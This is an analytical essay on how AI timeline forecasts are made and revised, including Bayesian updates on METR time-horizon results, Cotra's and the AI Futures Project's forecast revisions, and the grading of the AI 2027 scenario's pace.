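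John Worrall argues that data used to set a parameter in a theory can support that value if the theory is true, but don't support the theory itself. If light is a wave, a two-slit experiment reveals the wavelength of sodium light, but using the result to set the wavelength doesn't show that light is a wave. Similarly, METR's data are good evidence for a particular doubling time if the trend is exponential, but setting the doubling time to match them doesn't help to show that the trend is exponential. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that it matters in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first, and argues that Maher's account is best understood as a less well-formulated version of his own.

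In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, Dellsén (2025) argues for the opposite of predictivism, on the grounds that data known before a theory was developed are less likely to have been manipulated to suit it. A similar bias could arise in AI forecasting without any dishonesty, for instance when forecasters settle unclear questions about their own predictions.

I think Keynes and Worrall are right that a forecast's date doesn't in itself count for or against a model. If two people publish the same model, with the same parameters and reasons, it makes no difference who published first. But the date is useful when we can't see how someone reached a forecast, and Hitchcock and Sober's analysis supports relying on it in those cases. It should therefore matter more for an essay such as Kokotajlo's, which rests on its author's judgement, than for Davidson's model, whose inputs anyone can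 inspect and change.

### Does short-term accuracy carry over to long-term questions?

If accurate forecasters tended to agree about the distant future, we could give their long-term views more weight. The Persuasion Tournament was partly designed to test whether they do. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

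Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of debate changed neither side's views much.

The AI Digest survey, which was entirely about AI, gave a similar result for timelines. Epoch AI reports that respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the five benchmarks, while those who expected this later averaged +0.059 (higher is better). The difference is tiny, since individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

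Respondents with short timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have a long timeline, because they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether AI can replace human workers. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades, so benchmark scores alone can't settle their disagreement.

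A third survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), provides weaker evidence because it measured how well participants predicted other people's opinions. It asked them to guess how their own group of experts would answer questions about digital minds. Of about 50 correlations between this skill and their other answers, four were statistically significant. If the tests were independent and no real connection existed, four or more would still appear about a quarter of the time. Participants who guessed better tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds, but that could easily be chance.

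The lack of a correlation in the tournament is less informative than it sounds, since 38 questions measure skill badly. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulated tournaments and found that even 100 questions were too few to reveal differences in long-term accuracy, because luck had so much influence on the scores. To see what this could do, suppose the true correlation between skill and a belief about AI risk is 0.3, but skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores. The correlation we should expect to observe is then

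0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15.

With 169 participants, that is at the threshold of statistical significance, so the study would miss a real connection of that size about half the time. The resolved questions also covered hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and skill at forecasting those topics may have little to do with judgement about AI.

Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate short-term forecasters believe about 2100, and they could all share the same mistake. These surveys give us little reason to adopt someone's long-term view just because they predicted last year's benchmarks well. Last year's results can still be relevant to a long-term forecast if they test an assumption on which it depends.

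How much it then changes the distant forecast depends on the size of that assumption's effect. Take someone who gives equal chances to fast and slow progress, and who expects AGI by 2035 with a probability of 60% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. Their overall probability is 40%. Evidence that favours fast progress by 4 to 1 raises the chance of fast progress to 80%, and the probability of AGI by 2035 to

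0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%.

Someone like Erdil, who doubts that benchmark progress leads directly to AGI, would put the two conditional probabilities closer together, so the same evidence would change their forecast less.

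## How should surprising news change a forecast?

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of almost 12 hours by METR's corrected estimate, well above what a doubling time of either seven or four months implied. Bayes' rule shows how far to shift belief between rival models after such a result, but forecasters still have to work out which part of the forecast was wrong. AI may already have been more capable than people thought, or it may have been improving faster. The measurement may also have been less precise than it looked, or a poorer guide to useful work.

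| What changes | What a forecaster could conclude from the 12 hours | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Current level | AI can already do longer tasks than expected, but improves at the old rate | Every later milestone comes earlier by about the same amount |
| Rate of progress | The horizon doubles faster than every seven months | Distant milestones come earlier by more than near ones |
| Width of the uncertainty | Progress, or its measurement, varies more than assumed | The range widens and the median may stay where it was |
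| Link to usefulness | These tasks are a better or worse guide to real work than assumed | Forecasts of scores and of automation move by different amounts |
| The model itself | The time horizon is the wrong quantity to extrapolate | The forecaster needs a different measure |

Whether a surprise is a one-time jump in level or a faster rate matters more for distant milestones. If the horizon doubled once unexpectedly and otherwise keeps doubling every seven months, all milestones come seven months earlier. If it now doubles every four months, a milestone 12 doublings away comes three years earlier.

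News should reduce uncertainty on average. If variance is the average squared distance from the mean, then

average variance after the news = variance before − variance of the updated mean.

A piece of news can make a forecaster more uncertain. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, told a reader that a year of slow progress might leave its forecasters less confident, because they would spread their probability over more years.

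### One measurement, three explanations

A forecaster might have thought AI time horizons were equally likely to double every seven months or every four. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. For Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, the seven-month trend implied about 406 minutes and the four-month trend about 484, but METR measured 719.

Suppose that measurements scatter around the true value in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5. The result was then 1.41 standard deviations above the seven-month forecast and 0.98 above the four-month one, which gives

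Bayes factor = e^((1.41² − 0.98²) / 2) ≈ 1.7.

The odds move only from 50–50 to about 63–37 in favour of four months, despite the large surprise, because both forecasts were too low and they differed by only 19% after ten weeks. The comparison that started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave stronger evidence because the trends had a year to separate.

Even the 63% depends on choices that someone could reasonably have made differently:

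| Change to the calculation | Probability of four-month doubling |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Measurement error of a factor of 2 instead of 1.5 | 54% |
| Starting value 20% lower | 68% |
| Opus 4.6 measured on private tasks only | 49% |

The lower starting value accounts for the March 2026 correction, which is in the 719-minute figure but not in the 320-minute figure that METR published in January. The last row uses 431 minutes for Opus 4.6 and leaves the starting value unchanged, because METR found that dropping the public tasks changed most other systems' horizons by only 5–10%.

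*Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a lead author on METR's original paper, argues that many people overstate the precision of these measurements, and objects to some of the conclusions they draw. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives a good example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously better, yet METR's intervals for the two overlap substantially. The test can show a trend over several years, but it's a poor guide to changes over a few months.

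A third possibility is that the horizon still doubles every seven months but doubled one extra time with this release. The forecaster gives this a 20% chance and each of the two steady trends 40%.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Forecast for Opus 4.6 | Probability after | Horizon at end of 2026 | Horizon at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling | 40% | 406 minutes | 25% | 20 hours | 65 hours |
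| Four-month doubling | 40% | 484 minutes | 42% | 52 hours | 416 hours |
| Seven-month doubling and one jump | 20% | 812 minutes | 33% | 39 hours | 129 hours |

The probability of the four-month trend now rises by two percentage points instead of 13, because the jump explains the result better. A forecaster who had not considered a jump would have attributed the whole surprise to faster progress.

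This comparison unfairly favors the jump hypothesis because the size of the jump was chosen after the result was known. If the forecaster treats jumps of 1.5, 2 and 3 times as equally likely, the probability of a jump rises to 28% instead of 33%. Results from later systems could help distinguish a jump from a faster trend, but all three hypotheses put the horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026, a range in which METR considers its current tasks unreliable.

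### News that a forecaster already expects

People sometimes claim that a rational forecaster can't predict the direction in which new evidence will move them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in 2023 why this is wrong. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will confirm it, should expect to become more confident. There is a 99% chance of going up to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero, so the average is still 99%. In general,

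probability now = sum of (chance of each piece of news × probability after it).

A forecaster can predict which way their probability will probably move, but the average change they expect must be zero. If they expect it to be higher on average next year, they should raise it today.

Carlsmith imagines someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% because GPT-6 still feels remote, they're ignoring news they think is likely.

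He had made a similar mistake. In an earlier report he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI exists, but he realised that he expected to be much more frightened at that point than an 8% risk would warrant.

The same rule applies to forecasts of dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that next year's systems will reliably do week-long tasks, and would put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60% if they do and 30% if they don't. Today's forecast should be the weighted average, 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%. A forecaster who currently says 35% should raise it to 48% now rather than wait for the new systems.

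The rule also limits how often forecasters should change their minds by a large amount. The chance that a probability will ever become *x* times as large can be at most 1 in *x*, since otherwise the average future probability would exceed the present one. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should see at most a 50% chance of ever raising that estimate to 10%.

One of Carlsmith's qualifications is that people shouldn't adopt a future estimate in advance if they know it will be biased. For example, a person with a fear of flying who knows they will overestimate the danger once they board shouldn't adopt that estimate beforehand. The same applies to a forecaster who always gets carried away by demonstrations.

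Some reasonable forecasts should also move in one direction most of the time. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Grace, a boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall, which would have a 10% chance of being deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead, a sign will indicate if there is no waterfall. The forecast therefore has an 80% chance of rising to 10% and a 20% chance of falling to zero.

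A forecast AGI date that keeps receding isn't necessarily irrational, although it may be. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, the median date is always between six and seven years away. There is a 90% chance that next year will pass without AGI, which would push the median back by a year. The chance that AGI does arrive balances this drift.

### How Cotra revised her forecasts

Ajeya Cotra publishes numerical forecasts and later scores them. In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, she reviewed her answers to the AI Digest survey from a year earlier. She placed third among 421 respondents, according to Epoch AI, but was too optimistic about almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, because she answered about a week before OpenAI announced o3.

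Her revenue forecast was much too low. She predicted about $17 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, but the survey's organisers put the outcome at $30.5 billion. Part of the error came from the outdated starting figure that also affected other respondents. Applying her growth rate to the companies' true starting revenue would have given about $24 billion.

She then made forecasts for the end of 2026:

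| Quantity | When she wrote | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Revenue rate of the three companies | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

From that starting horizon, doubling every seven months would give about 18 hours by the end of the year, while doubling every four months would give about 47 hours. Cotra knew that progress might have sped up, but her median forecast stayed close to the older seven-month trend.

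By early March, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast of 24 hours was much too low. Reaching 24 hours from 12 would take only one doubling in almost 11 months, slower than even the old trend. Updating the starting level but not the growth rate would have raised her forecast to about 35 hours. Instead, she guessed over 100 hours on Planned Obsolescence (2026), which implies a doubling about every three and a half months.

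METR's headline estimate of 12 hours wasn't enough on its own to justify a large revision. Its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and extending the seven-month trend from the private-task value of about seven hours gives 21 hours, close to Cotra's original forecast. But Cotra also looked at individual tasks, which were better evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

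Cotra also questioned whether the time horizon would remain meaningful. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project is fairly easy to divide. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, they might be able to divide much longer projects into parts and complete them, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts that this would work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

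In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) revisited ten other predictions from January. Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance that AI could do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones.

| Subject | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
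| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
| Making games | Make a basic visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as admired examples | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

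The last task was ambiguous. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but readers doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper alone.

Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The number of successes supports this less clearly. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By 13 August, 60% of the forecast period had passed, so an even pace would have produced three, and the table contains three or four. If she expected most successes late in the year because systems keep improving, then three or four by August is more than she predicted. The evidence for faster progress is strongest in mathematics, and in other areas it rests on very few tasks.

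### When two kinds of task come apart

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revises an estimate of AI time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its author had expected these horizons to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thinks they are about 20 times as long, and that more than 100 times is plausible.

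He thinks this is because an AI system can write its own tests for such a task and then keep improving its solution until it passes. A bad decision does little harm, because the tests expose it. In two large software projects, his agents each completed what looked like 3–12 months of human work per project, although the code was of low quality. On a hard AI research task, where progress depended more on choosing good ideas, they completed between a few days and a little over a week of human work.

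This finding could support either a later or an earlier date for automated research. Much AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgement, so impressive results on easily checked software are weaker evidence of research automation than they appear. He also thinks AI's judgement is improving considerably more slowly than its other abilities. But very fast, cheap programming could speed up research, and he hadn't expected AI to do such large tasks yet. Overall, he raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

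He also reports that AI's horizon on randomly chosen work inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. For Opus 4.6, that would be four to six hours. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not on tasks that take a company's own engineers a full day. Even at the old rate of progress, a four-hour horizon would grow to eight hours, a full working day, by about September 2026. The forecast therefore looks several months too cautious on ordinary company work, a much smaller error than on easily checked tasks.

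In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when an automatic test scored it. This is another reason to treat scores and usefulness separately. A forecaster can therefore raise a time-horizon forecast a lot while raising a forecast of automated jobs only a little.

### Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed the direction of their forecast revisions within a year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They later said these medians had moved earlier by a year and a half, so the April 2026 dates below subtract that amount from the listed dates.

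| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their forecasts to later dates, in large part because they changed their models. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 after correcting their timelines model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, then to 2035 after early results from a new model. Kokotajlo said in November that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

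The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the move back to earlier dates. The forecasts are for the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

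Part of that change came from METR's revised tasks, which made the measured trend steeper without any change in AI. New systems then continued the fast trend. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he now thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year rather than three. On a simple exponential trend, the lower requirement takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which accounts for about six months of the year-and-a-half change. Lowering it was a judgement about what AI needs to be able to do, and measuring how fast AI is improving can't confirm that judgement.

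They gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research soon. They reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some do must be at least weak evidence for it. This follows from the rule about averages, because if the absence of some evidence would make a forecast less likely, its presence must make the forecast more likely.

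After seeing the same news, Kokotajlo and Lifland still had forecasts that differed by about two years. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog attributes their largest difference outside the model to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. By then it had added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Both new methods gave dates similar to those from the time-horizon method, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident, though the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. They also clarified that their dates now assume the fastest progress that is technically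 feasible, with no government slowdown. The difference between these dates and April's therefore reflects both new evidence and a change in the question.

### Why did the Metaculus median move later?

Between 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" moved later, to August 2028. This seems to conflict with the revisions by Cotra, Redwood's author and the AI Futures Project, who all concluded in early 2026 that AI was moving faster than they had thought.

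The choice of dates explains some of the conflict. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were also one to two years later in April 2026 than in April 2025. Their medians had moved later and then partway back, which a comparison of only those two dates doesn't show.

Forecasts also change as time passes. A forecaster who gave weakly general AI a reasonable chance of arriving in 2025 had to move that probability to later years when it didn't arrive. The median date can then move later even if progress is as fast as expected, especially if the original date was only a year or two away.

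The question itself may also help explain the later date. It requires one system to meet several specific conditions, including passing a demanding conversation test and learning an old video game from limited play. AI could get vastly better at software without anyone running those tests, so news about time horizons should affect this date less than the date of an Automated Coder. The forecasters also change from year to year, and this platform's medians have moved by many years before without any obvious cause. We can't tell from the published median how much each of these contributed, so its later date is weak evidence that progress has slowed.

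### Should repeated underestimates raise every forecast?

Since forecasters have often expected too little progress, it's tempting to make every new forecast more aggressive. How much to correct depends on how much of the past error was a lasting bias and how much was luck. If a forecaster has made *n* independent errors that average some amount, a simple statistical model suggests correcting by the fraction

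n / (n + variance due to luck / variance due to bias).

If luck and bias vary equally, a forecaster should correct the next forecast by half the size of a single error, or by 80% of the average of four independent errors. For example, after one forecast that was too low by a factor of two, the forecaster should raise the next one by a factor of about 1.4. Four errors with the same cause, such as those in the Persuasion Tournament, justify little more correction than one error does.

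Redwood's author changed his mind only a little when Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 exceeded his expectations, reasoning roughly that some releases are bound to be better than expected. He changed it more when Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again.

Applying the same correction to every forecast would also have made some worse. Cotra's 2025 forecasts were too high on most benchmarks and too low on revenue, so raising them all would have improved her revenue forecast but worsened most of her benchmark forecasts. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, although their arguments for rapid progress had been sound. Epoch AI advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much, since the error might have been chance. It said individuals should still learn from their own errors, because they had started with different beliefs.

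Forecasters can correct for the same error twice. If they have already shortened the doubling time from seven months to four because earlier forecasts were too low, they shouldn't then make the resulting date even earlier because forecasts are usually too low.

In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. In August, she saw no need to raise that estimate automatically just because easier milestones had come early. She had chosen those milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. People she respected had also told her in January that her forecasts were probably somewhat too aggressive.

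A correction seems most justified for revenue, since the forecasts of both Cotra and the median survey respondent were too low by nearly a factor of two. Cotra appears to have intended to make one. She described her median of $110 billion for December 2026 as roughly a fivefold increase, matching her best guess for the previous year's growth. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion, and fivefold growth would give about $150 billion.

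## How is a scenario corrected once part of it has been tested?

A forecaster can correct a revenue forecast without changing a time-horizon forecast, but a scenario puts both on one calendar, so its early results can change the date of everything that follows. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems help it do AI research. Around the start of 2027 these systems take over all of its programming, and within that year they lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The authors call this last stage the takeoff. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again.

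They also filled it with numbers, so that they could later measure how far along the story the world had got. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the method in four steps:

1. write a detailed, concrete path for the future;
2. wait;
3. check whether events are roughly following the path and, if they are, estimate how fast;
4. speed up or slow down the rest of the path to match.

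The third step produces a pace multiplier:

pace multiplier = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time reality takes to reach it.

Both times are measured from April 2025, when the scenario came out and OpenAI was worth about $300 billion. In the scenario, a company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two to three months after that start. OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, in October. The multiplier is therefore between 0.33 and 0.5, and Lifland has put it at 0.44.

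If reality hasn't reached the predicted level, a grader can compare the gains instead. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, which on a straight line gives

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 0.19.

### The first grading

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The estimate only covered progress through the end of 2025, so it excluded Claude Opus 4.6.

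| Subject | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
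| Speed-up of AI software research | A steady rise during 2025 | By the end of 2025, about what the authors had assumed for the start | Far behind |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Similar growth, though perhaps no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier outside grading, was more favorable. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which put the world about a month behind the scenario. That finding is hard to reconcile with the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which was still only 80.9% at the end of the year. Even a one-month delay would grow over time if it reflects a slower pace. Covering five months of the scenario in six gives a pace multiplier of 0.83, and at that pace an event 21 months into the scenario would arrive about four months late.

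The time-horizon result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's measurements were moving at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve in the first published graph, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a corrected curve from the same 2025 model. Adjusting the scenario's dates by one figure rather than the other shifts the start of the takeoff by about a year.

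The ambiguity grows later in the scenario. At the scenario's speed, the 80% time horizon should reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026 according to the 2025 model, but about a working year, roughly 17 times as long, according to the project's newer model. A reader asked which of the two was the prediction. A scenario that gives a date for the automation of programming doesn't determine the time horizon at each point before then, so the answer depends on which model is used to draw the curve.

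A multiplier below 1 also doesn't show that the authors were too optimistic. A note they added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 says that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, whereas a central version of the scenario reached that milestone in March 2027. At a constant pace, arriving in mid-2030 would mean a multiplier of about 0.37. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace was therefore considerably faster than his median implied.

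### When the starting point was wrong

The project measured the research speed-up against a starting value it no longer believed. After *AI 2027* came out, METR reported an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The project concluded that AI had been helping research less than it had assumed.

Some invented numbers show what this does to the multiplier. Suppose the scenario has AI making research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and 1.5 times as fast by the end of the year. In reality the speed-up rises from 1.0 to 1.25. Progress against the scenario's line is

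(1.25 − 1.2) / (1.5 − 1.2) = 0.17,

although the real increase of 0.25 was 83% of the predicted 0.30. The project's actual figure for this item was also about 17%.

One critic thought the 17% mattered more than the overall 65%, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo replied that the line had roughly the expected slope but started lower. The AI Futures Project said this arguably meant the forecast was graded "unfairly harshly", but it was very unsure how large the speed-up was.

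The reply is reasonable, but it means the fourth step gives the wrong correction for this item. Stretching the calendar at 17% would delay the start of the takeoff from January 2027 to 2035. If the line is simply lower, it is better to delay every date by the same amount. At the end of 2025, reality had reached a point that the scenario placed seven or eight months earlier, so the takeoff would start around August 2027.

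### How to combine the results

The overall figure depends heavily on how the project averaged the 15 predictions. Averaging the predictions within each category first, then combining the categories, gave 58–66%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The difference comes mainly from compute, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. If those seven had an average pace of exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 to produce an overall mean of 0.75. Giving compute one-fifth of the weight instead of seven-fifteenths would then bring the total down to

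0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.62,

which is within the project's range.

The authors preferred to average by category because most of their uncertainty is about how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI system, and they can observe capability directly. A second good reason is that seven figures about compute are likely to rise and fall together, so counting them separately would treat one success as seven. Averaging by category also made their scenario look worse, so the choice is less suspicious. But no weight is obviously correct for a company's valuation, for example, and someone who thinks the takeoff depends mostly on compute could defend the higher figure.

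Averaging multipliers also tends to make delays look too short. If one requirement for a milestone moves at half the expected pace and another at one and a half times, the average multiplier is 1, so the milestone appears to be on schedule. But work that takes 12 months in the scenario would take 24 months at the first pace and 8 at the second, an average of 16. If both requirements must be met, the milestone takes 24 months. The right way to combine the multipliers therefore depends on whether fast progress in one area can make up for slow progress in another.

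### Moving the takeoff

Once the grader has a multiplier, the correction is

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace multiplier.

In the scenario the takeoff begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace, these become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Applying the formula to the other averages gives:

| Pace | How the predictions are averaged | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
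|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | By category, lower figure | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | The project's headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | By prediction, mean | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | By prediction, median | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The authors then allowed for slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers. They set up their computer model to reproduce the stretched dates without this slowdown, then added it and ran the model again. This moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their model leaves out the possibility that AI might help design and make chips, which would shorten the takeoff.

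Stretching the takeoff is harder to justify than stretching the years before it. Until AI does most of the research, progress depends largely on people and budgets, and slow progress in 2025 is evidence about both. After that, it depends more on how much AI speeds up its own development, which the 2025 results hardly tested. Kokotajlo expected a takeoff of about one year, while the adjusted projection has two, so he evidently didn't apply the multiplier to the whole timeline.

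### The revisions of 2026

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate of the pace to roughly 70–90%, depending on the choice of measures and averages, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They calculated that at 75%, AI would automate programming in mid-2027.

Because the multiplier is an average over the whole period since April 2025, a small rise in it means a larger rise in the recent pace. At 65%, events had covered about six months of the scenario by the end of 2025. At 75%, they had covered about 12 months by mid-August 2026. Between those dates, they would have moved at about 87% of the scenario's pace.

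Some of that increase may have come from changes in which predictions were graded. The AI Futures Project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. It also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace, so the net effect is unclear. Old predictions do become less relevant, but grading the original list alongside the new one would have shown how much of the increase came from faster progress and how much from the change in predictions.

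Kokotajlo noted that the grading gave about the same date as the project's three other methods. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the grading uses much of the same evidence as they do. He gave it little weight himself, moving his forecast for the automation of programming only one month earlier.

A larger revision followed in November. After studying research at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They calculate that this put the world five months ahead of *AI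 2027*.

Nineteen months after publication, the world had therefore reached a point that the scenario placed at 24 months, a multiplier of about 1.26. Three months earlier, the research speed-up had still been much further behind schedule than most other measures. The earlier figure covered only software research, while the new one covers progress overall, but a forecast that assumed a constant pace of 75% would still not have predicted such a change. The project's full model did little better. In August, Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at less than 4%.

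Outsiders can't fully check the new estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors. The result also depends on systems the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi says that someone looking only at released systems could still argue that, apart from one jump, the underlying rate hadn't changed. Anyone who grades the scenario from public data alone may therefore get a lower multiplier.

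The same calculation at the bottom of METR's range gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 times instead of 1.7. The five-month lead is therefore much less certain than the $20 billion revenue figure, although it concerns the most important part of the scenario.

### Does the world follow the same path?

A multiplier can describe a delay but not a different order of events. In the scenario, China combines its AI projects in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring computing power. By August the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this, though it might still happen later. OpenBrain also leads its rivals by three to nine months in the scenario, whereas the project estimated the real lead at two months or less. A closer race could change how companies behave, and adjusting the dates would not account for that.

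The November result may be a more serious example. In the scenario, AI doesn't speed up progress by 1.7 times until about April 2027, after programming has been automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running its systems. These figures don't look like full automation of programming, although METR studied Anthropic rather than OpenAI. If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic's agents have similar gaps, then the acceleration came before the automation that was supposed to cause it, and the world is ahead of the scenario on acceleration but behind it on automating programming.

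In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes more broadly that *AI 2027* greatly overestimates the length of task that AI can complete in real research. He compares the scenario's implied time horizons with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. He also finds that, at 80% reliability, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. METR's tasks favour work that a computer can score, so both the scenario and its good grade on time horizons could share that bias. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published enough detail. His evidence and METR's come mostly from different companies, so they could both be right.

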